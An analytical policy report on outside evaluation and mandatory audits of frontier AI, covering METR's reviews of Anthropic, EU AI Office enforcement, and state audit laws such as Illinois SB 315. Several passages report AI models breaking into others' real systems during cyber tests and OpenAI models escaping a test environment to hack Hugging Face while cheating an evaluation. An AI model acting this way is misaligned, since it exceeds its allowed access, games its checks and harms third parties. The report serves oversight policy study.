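Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and after its comments Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor points and none of their conclusions. The outcome was creditable, but a company that disliked a review could use the same terms to suppress it.

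METR got better access for its next review, published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* draws on extensive nonpublic data and the private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This review was close to an audit, because METR checked a company's claim about itself against a threshold the company had set. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any conclusion depended on the redacted material.

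Anthropic had already announced a closer arrangement on 15 October, under which six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The Code does not require this much.

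When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised the arrangement a month earlier, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it would not amount to real oversight. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the job.

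METR's published criticisms suggest that it does not simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. The concern about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion but cannot make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The Code's definition of independence does not mention friendships. There might be a question about operational dependence if Anthropic ever presented a team working inside the company, on the company's equipment, as its independent evaluator under the Code.

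There is some evidence that preparing for an outside review is useful in itself. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems belonging to others during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found more records, which contained a fourth incident.

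The same incidents show that outside evaluators can create risks too. One evaluation partner built all four tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. An evaluator that tests models without their usual safeguards needs secure facilities as well as expertise, so fewer organisations can do this work.

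Other companies have also given METR access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a four-week pilot, starting on 16 February, in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their company's control. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases it noted. Meta took part although it had refused to sign the Code, which suggests that a company may accept outside assessment on terms it can negotiate even if it dislikes a legal commitment to it.

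### How many organisations can do this work?

The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists ten outside evaluators for the eight companies it covers. Three are government institutes in Britain, the United States and China, one is Microsoft's red team, and the other six are independent organisations. One of the six, Apollo Research, worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The field is still small, although the true number is higher because Google and xAI did not name their evaluators.

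A British contract suggests that more firms would like the work. The UK AI Security Institute received 18 tenders when it sought a partner for evaluations of cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. The institute awarded the contract in July 2025. The number of bids makes a general shortage of evaluators less plausible, at least in these two areas, but it doesn't show how many bidders were good enough or how many could take on a frontier model at a few weeks' notice.

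The AI Office is still developing independence and qualification requirements for outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help develop them at a workshop planned for 15 July, more than a year after the Code's publication. The Office also has a Network of Evaluators, made up of people and organisations that attended one of two earlier workshops and agreed to join. Membership shows interest and some relevant background, but it is not an accreditation.

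The AI Office draws on the same small pool of evaluators as the companies. In 2025 it opened a €9 million tender for technical help in assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. Contractors would define risk scenarios and thresholds and build new evaluation tools, according to the tender notice reproduced in lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija*. Only the Commission would hold these tools, which matters because developers cannot train their models to pass private tests.

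FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, leads the consortium for the first lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026) lists itself, SaferAI and GovAI among the other members. Technopolis Group announced its role in the lot on sociotechnical risks in *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

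FAR.AI and SecureBio had both tested GPT-5 for OpenAI. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sit on the European Commission's scientific panel. The Commission requires panel members to declare their interests, and there is no sign that any of them has acted improperly. But the overlap confirms the worry from 2023 that a few specialists would work for everyone. It could also make it harder for the Commission to find independent experts for a formal evaluation of an OpenAI model.

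### The AI Office's capacity

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams when its enforcement powers began. Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34. Two other counts are close to the safety team's 38. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that carries out evaluations, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 40 people working on safety.

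These teams have to read every Model Report, handle incident reports, manage the contractors and prepare cases, all for several developers that release new models every few months. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The advice is sensible, though SaferAI is one of the AI Office's contractors.

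The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, whose responsibilities include model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Abate is also a member of the scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has not announced any qualified alert from the panel.

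### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that every recipient had to answer general questions, and that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler draws on experience as a representative of such providers.

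Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers gave to outside evaluators and what they did with outside safety recommendations. These are the right questions, since the Code leaves both matters largely to the provider. The answers could show the AI Office whether providers treat a week of prompting as "adequate" access or give evaluators more.

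It is not clear how many companies had to answer the Commission's information requests. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, but according to Euractiv that figure applies to the questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the safety questions had gone to only some of the most advanced developers because the Commission was already in close contact with others. She did not name any developers.

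The requests followed a serious incident in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on an evaluation, as Stan reports. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

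The Commission took a harder tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for the companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could evaluate, restrict or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Their availability matters because the Act's duties for providers apply only to models on the EU market.

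In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has not publicly confirmed the companies' names. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said only that it had sent requests on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

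Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing, because it excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The objection is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company could yet use, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's fourth incident. It is weaker for one already on sale, and one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol, according to Stan. A provider's duty to manage the risks of a marketed model does not obviously stop when its own staff are testing it. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could do little about what happens during the tests that the Code asks providers to run before release.

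By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine, a formal evaluation of any model, or an order to reduce a risk. It could have started an evaluation without saying so, and the companies' replies to its questions are confidential. Four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case, but Uuk (2026) reported in October, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, that critics were unhappy with the pace and resources of enforcement. Touzet had predicted in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. The sixth month ends in early February 2027.

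## Why did mandatory audits fail in Brussels and pass in Illinois?

In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first American law that makes large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. EU legislators had considered similar ideas in 2023 and dropped them. Five explanations are plausible: company lobbying, governments' hopes for their own AI firms, the December 2023 deadline, a lack of auditors and standards, and a legal tradition of self-assessment.

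Mandatory audits failed in Brussels through two separate decisions. Between March and June 2023, the Parliament reduced its audit plan to an optional example. In October and November, the Spanish presidency and the Commission removed compulsory outside checks from the drafts.

### Company lobbying

The best evidence for this explanation would be a negotiator's admission that they changed the text at a company's request, but no negotiator has said this. The next best would be a draft that adopted a company's idea soon after the company proposed it. The closest example is the presidency's acceptance of internal red-teaming soon after Google suggested it.

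Critics of the industry think lobbying was decisive. *Innovation or irrelevance*, a study by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, concludes that the lobbying worked and that self-regulation "prevailed" in the final Act. The Act contains binding duties and fines, so this is an overstatement. It is closer to the truth for outside checks, since providers ended up free to test their own models.

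Lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, because the big technology companies had also lobbied against the Digital Services Act (DSA), and it still passed with compulsory yearly audits. According to SOMO, Google planned to "reset the political narrative" with help from academics and think tanks, and companies paid consultancies for studies predicting economic losses. The companies did win concessions on targeted advertising.

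### Hopes for European AI companies

France, home to Mistral, and Germany, home to Aleph Alpha, led the opposition, which is consistent with governments protecting promising national developers. Jascha Bareis concluded in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that France, Germany and Italy acted under pressure from both companies. According to Social Europe, officials from the three countries met industry representatives in October 2023 to discuss cooperation on AI. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, then called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI.

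The timing weakens this explanation, because the presidency had allowed internal red-teaming before the governments revolted. National champions are also an unlikely explanation for what the Parliament did in the spring of 2023, since Mistral didn't open its Brussels lobbying office until that summer.

Aleph Alpha had also signed a proposal for independent audits of closed models, so a German government that wanted to help the company had no obvious reason to reject every outside check.

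### The December deadline

Negotiators were supposed to finish by 6 December so that the law could pass before the European elections. Compulsory outside checks were already missing from the presidency's text of 28 November, which suggests that the deadline was not the decisive reason for their removal. If it had been, the checks should have stayed in the text until the final days of bargaining.

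The deadline helps explain why the Parliament didn't get mandatory audits back into the law. Its negotiators risked losing the whole law if they held out, which gave more leverage to the governments that wanted fewer rules. But the terms for general-purpose AI were settled early in the final trilogue, so negotiators could probably have discussed outside testers for longer if anyone had insisted.

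### Too few auditors and no standards

This is the only one of the five reasons that legislators put in writing, in a recital to the Parliament's text of June 2023.

The immaturity of audit methods does not seem to have been decisive, because legislators have required audits despite it. The EU had already done so under the DSA, and Illinois lawmakers later did so for frontier AI, even though opponents made almost the same complaint that companies had made in Brussels. Stanford CRFM's plan for the AI Office to certify auditors also offered a way around the problem.

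A lack of standards seems to explain what kind of audit a legislature chooses better than whether it requires one. Illinois chose audits that check whether a company followed its own written procedures, which is much easier than certifying that a model is safe.

### A tradition of self-assessment

The AI Act follows EU product law, so self-assessment was probably the natural result once the drafts stopped specifying who should test a model.

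This tradition still allowed outside checks, such as those by notified bodies and under the DSA. Stanford CRFM cited the AI Act's legal basis in product safety as a reason to favour transparency rules, but not as an obstacle to audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) cites the DSA as part of the trend that the Illinois law follows.

SOMO argues that industry helped to create this tradition for AI. By its count, 37 of the 56 members of the expert group that advised the Commission from 2018 represented the technology industry, and the Commission then chose product safety rules over an approach based on fundamental rights. Industry may have had this influence, but the Commission made its choice before foundation models were a political issue, so companies can't have sought it to avoid audits of those models.

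Mandatory audits probably failed in Brussels for several of these reasons. The Parliament could defend softening its plan in the spring because audit methods were immature. Pressure from companies and governments then probably led to the removal of the presidency's stronger version in the autumn, and the deadline made it hard to restore. How much each factor mattered is uncertain, because the negotiators have not explained their choices and most published accounts that stress lobbying come from critics of the industry.

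### The audit clause in four American bills

American state legislators also dropped audits several times before Illinois adopted them.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. Companies had made a similar argument in Brussels. Newsom also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that concern for local industry was a motive outside Europe too. He did not criticise the audit requirement.

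A California working group on AI policy later recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A July 2025 draft of SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, would have required them from 2030. Lawmakers removed the clause before Newsom signed the bill that September. Under the final law, large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire any.

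Something similar happened in New York. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Bores thought AI developers should have to meet four requirements, including a third-party review. The first version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a yearly independent audit. The developer would have published a redacted report, and the state's attorney general could have demanded the full one.

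A coalition opposed the audits in a letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, arguing that such requirements would be a barrier for new developers. The version that the New York State Assembly and Senate passed in June omitted the audit clause. The letter may have contributed, but there is no public explanation of the change.

Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated until December and replaced much of the bill with text from SB 53. Lawmakers had removed the audits six months earlier, so her changes cannot explain their loss. Two accounts of the Illinois law get this history wrong. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) states that New York first passed an audit requirement, and Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York required a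 single audit. The amended law, published by the New York State Assembly, requires only that large developers describe and report their use of third parties.

| Bill and version | Audit clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, August 2024 | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Governor vetoed the bill |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yearly independent audit from 2030 | Lawmakers removed the clause |
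| California SB 53, final | None; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2025 | Yearly independent audit, starting about three months after enactment | Lawmakers removed the clause by June 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, final | None; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Governor signed the bill |

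Illinois repeated much of New York's discarded audit clause almost word for word, including the assessment of the company's internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. New York's clause had followed SB 1047.

### What auditors in Illinois must check

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The mandate applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It will cover fewer companies than the EU's top tier, which has a computing threshold one-tenth as high and no revenue test.

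The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally.

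The auditor checks several things:

- whether the company has a framework that covers the required subjects, and whether it has kept to it;
- whether it has published the required report with each new model, including the extent of any outside evaluation;
- whether it has sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use;
- whether it has made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

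*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the audit clause refers only to the section on frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in another section, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have to check that a company had reported an incident within the 72-hour limit.

The auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. This is an audit in the strict sense, which the EU's Code of Practice does not require. But it may involve no testing of a model. The auditor can see the "materials" it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the law does not expressly mention access to the model. The company can also make the auditor read documents on company premises without taking notes, which could slow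 the work.

The main weakness, as Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty, is that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release a dangerous model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that some existing frameworks are too vague to audit, such as one that promises only that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice. The law could even encourage vagueness, since a company that makes fewer precise promises has fewer to break.

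Illinois's rules on auditor independence are fairly limited. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Illinois did not copy the DSA's ten-year limit on using the same firm or its explicit ban on auditors who have recently sold the company related services. A company could replace an auditor that criticizes it, as X did under the DSA.

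The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Officials can request access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security information. New York's original clause would have given the attorney general the full text.

A company that fails to arrange an audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A critical audit does not trigger a penalty by itself, but it could give the Illinois attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. These penalties are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so publicity may be the stronger incentive.

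The framework and audit duties in Illinois do not start until 1 January 2028, so nobody yet knows how auditors will interpret "substantially complied" or how much companies will redact.

### Support and opposition in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and Anthropic's representatives attended the signing. In April, the two companies had been on opposite sides of an Illinois dispute over liability for AI catastrophes, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

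Several trade associations opposed the audits. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called them an "impossible" obligation because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. NetChoice also objected to a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the enacted law contains no such ban.

CCIA, another trade association, asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill and study the idea first in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It cited Virginia, which had told a state department to examine whether independent verification was feasible and whether the state could license the verifiers. CCIA's members include Google and Meta, according to SOMO, though the association's view may not match that of every member. Neither company immediately replied when a reporter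 asked about the bill, according to an account relayed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*.

Lawmakers addressed some of these complaints. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing in an early version to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that amendments clarified who could do the work, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency had asked for changes.

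The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the lack of auditors a weak objection, because companies have until 2028 to prepare and the law will create demand for them. The extra time helps, but the law doesn't designate a body to write the standards. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing that has no settled meaning for frontier AI.

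A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would deal with this more directly. It would add yearly verification to the RAISE Act. Developers could choose any verifier until 2029, then only state-accredited ones. The verifier would also report where a company's framework was too unclear to check, which would give companies less reason to make vague promises.

### What had changed since 2023

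By 2026, auditors could check major developers against the developers' own published frameworks for catastrophic risk. New York's legislators noted in the amended RAISE Act that publishing these frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers. In 2023 this practice had barely begun, and the EU negotiators would have had to agree on criteria from scratch. By 2026, more organisations also had experience examining frontier models and companies' claims about them, although few had done a full audit.

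Illinois also had less to decide. California and New York had already enacted rules on frameworks, transparency and incidents, so Illinois could copy most of its law from theirs and argue about one addition, the audits. In Brussels, the audits were part of a dispute about whether to regulate foundation models at all.

The risks also seemed less hypothetical. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, cited an attack on a water utility that involved AI, and alluded to Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking abilities. Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

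The change in company positions may have mattered most. In Brussels, Google and Microsoft opposed compulsory outside checks. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. By 2026, two of the companies most directly affected by SB 315 supported it, which made it harder for trade associations to argue that compliance was impossible.

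It is unclear, though, whether support from OpenAI and Anthropic made the law possible or whether they supported it because the audit was mild. Both companies already published frameworks, and METR had reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI also had a strategic reason to support the law. One of its representatives told Illinois senators that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction, and a company might prefer that to many different state rules.

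Local industry explains some of the difference between the states. Most major developers are in California, so Illinois had less to lose if they disliked the law. But this does not explain why New York also dropped its audits.

### Positions at the end of 2026

The leading developers now disagree more about who should set the rules than about whether outsiders should examine their models. OpenAI published a proposal for federal legislation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, than on the institutions that would assess companies. If Congress adopted preemption quickly and left those institutions for later, developers could escape state audits before any federal ones existed.

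Eight days later Anthropic proposed compulsory independent testing. According to Quartz (2026), the plan would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. Under the plan, the government could block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond SB 315, which doesn't require outside testing of models or let the state stop a release.

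Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further in November 2026, calling for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Under the plan, developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but that did not commit them to this plan.

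David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes companies shaping regulation to benefit themselves, for instance by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal weaken this charge because they would exempt most start-ups. But a company that already works closely with outside evaluators would have a head start on rivals of a similar size, and it could gain more if it also helped write the standards.

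The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Illinois prepared for a federal law by letting companies comply with federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules include independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. Congress could still override the Illinois law entirely, with or without replacing the audits, before the first auditor starts work in 2028.
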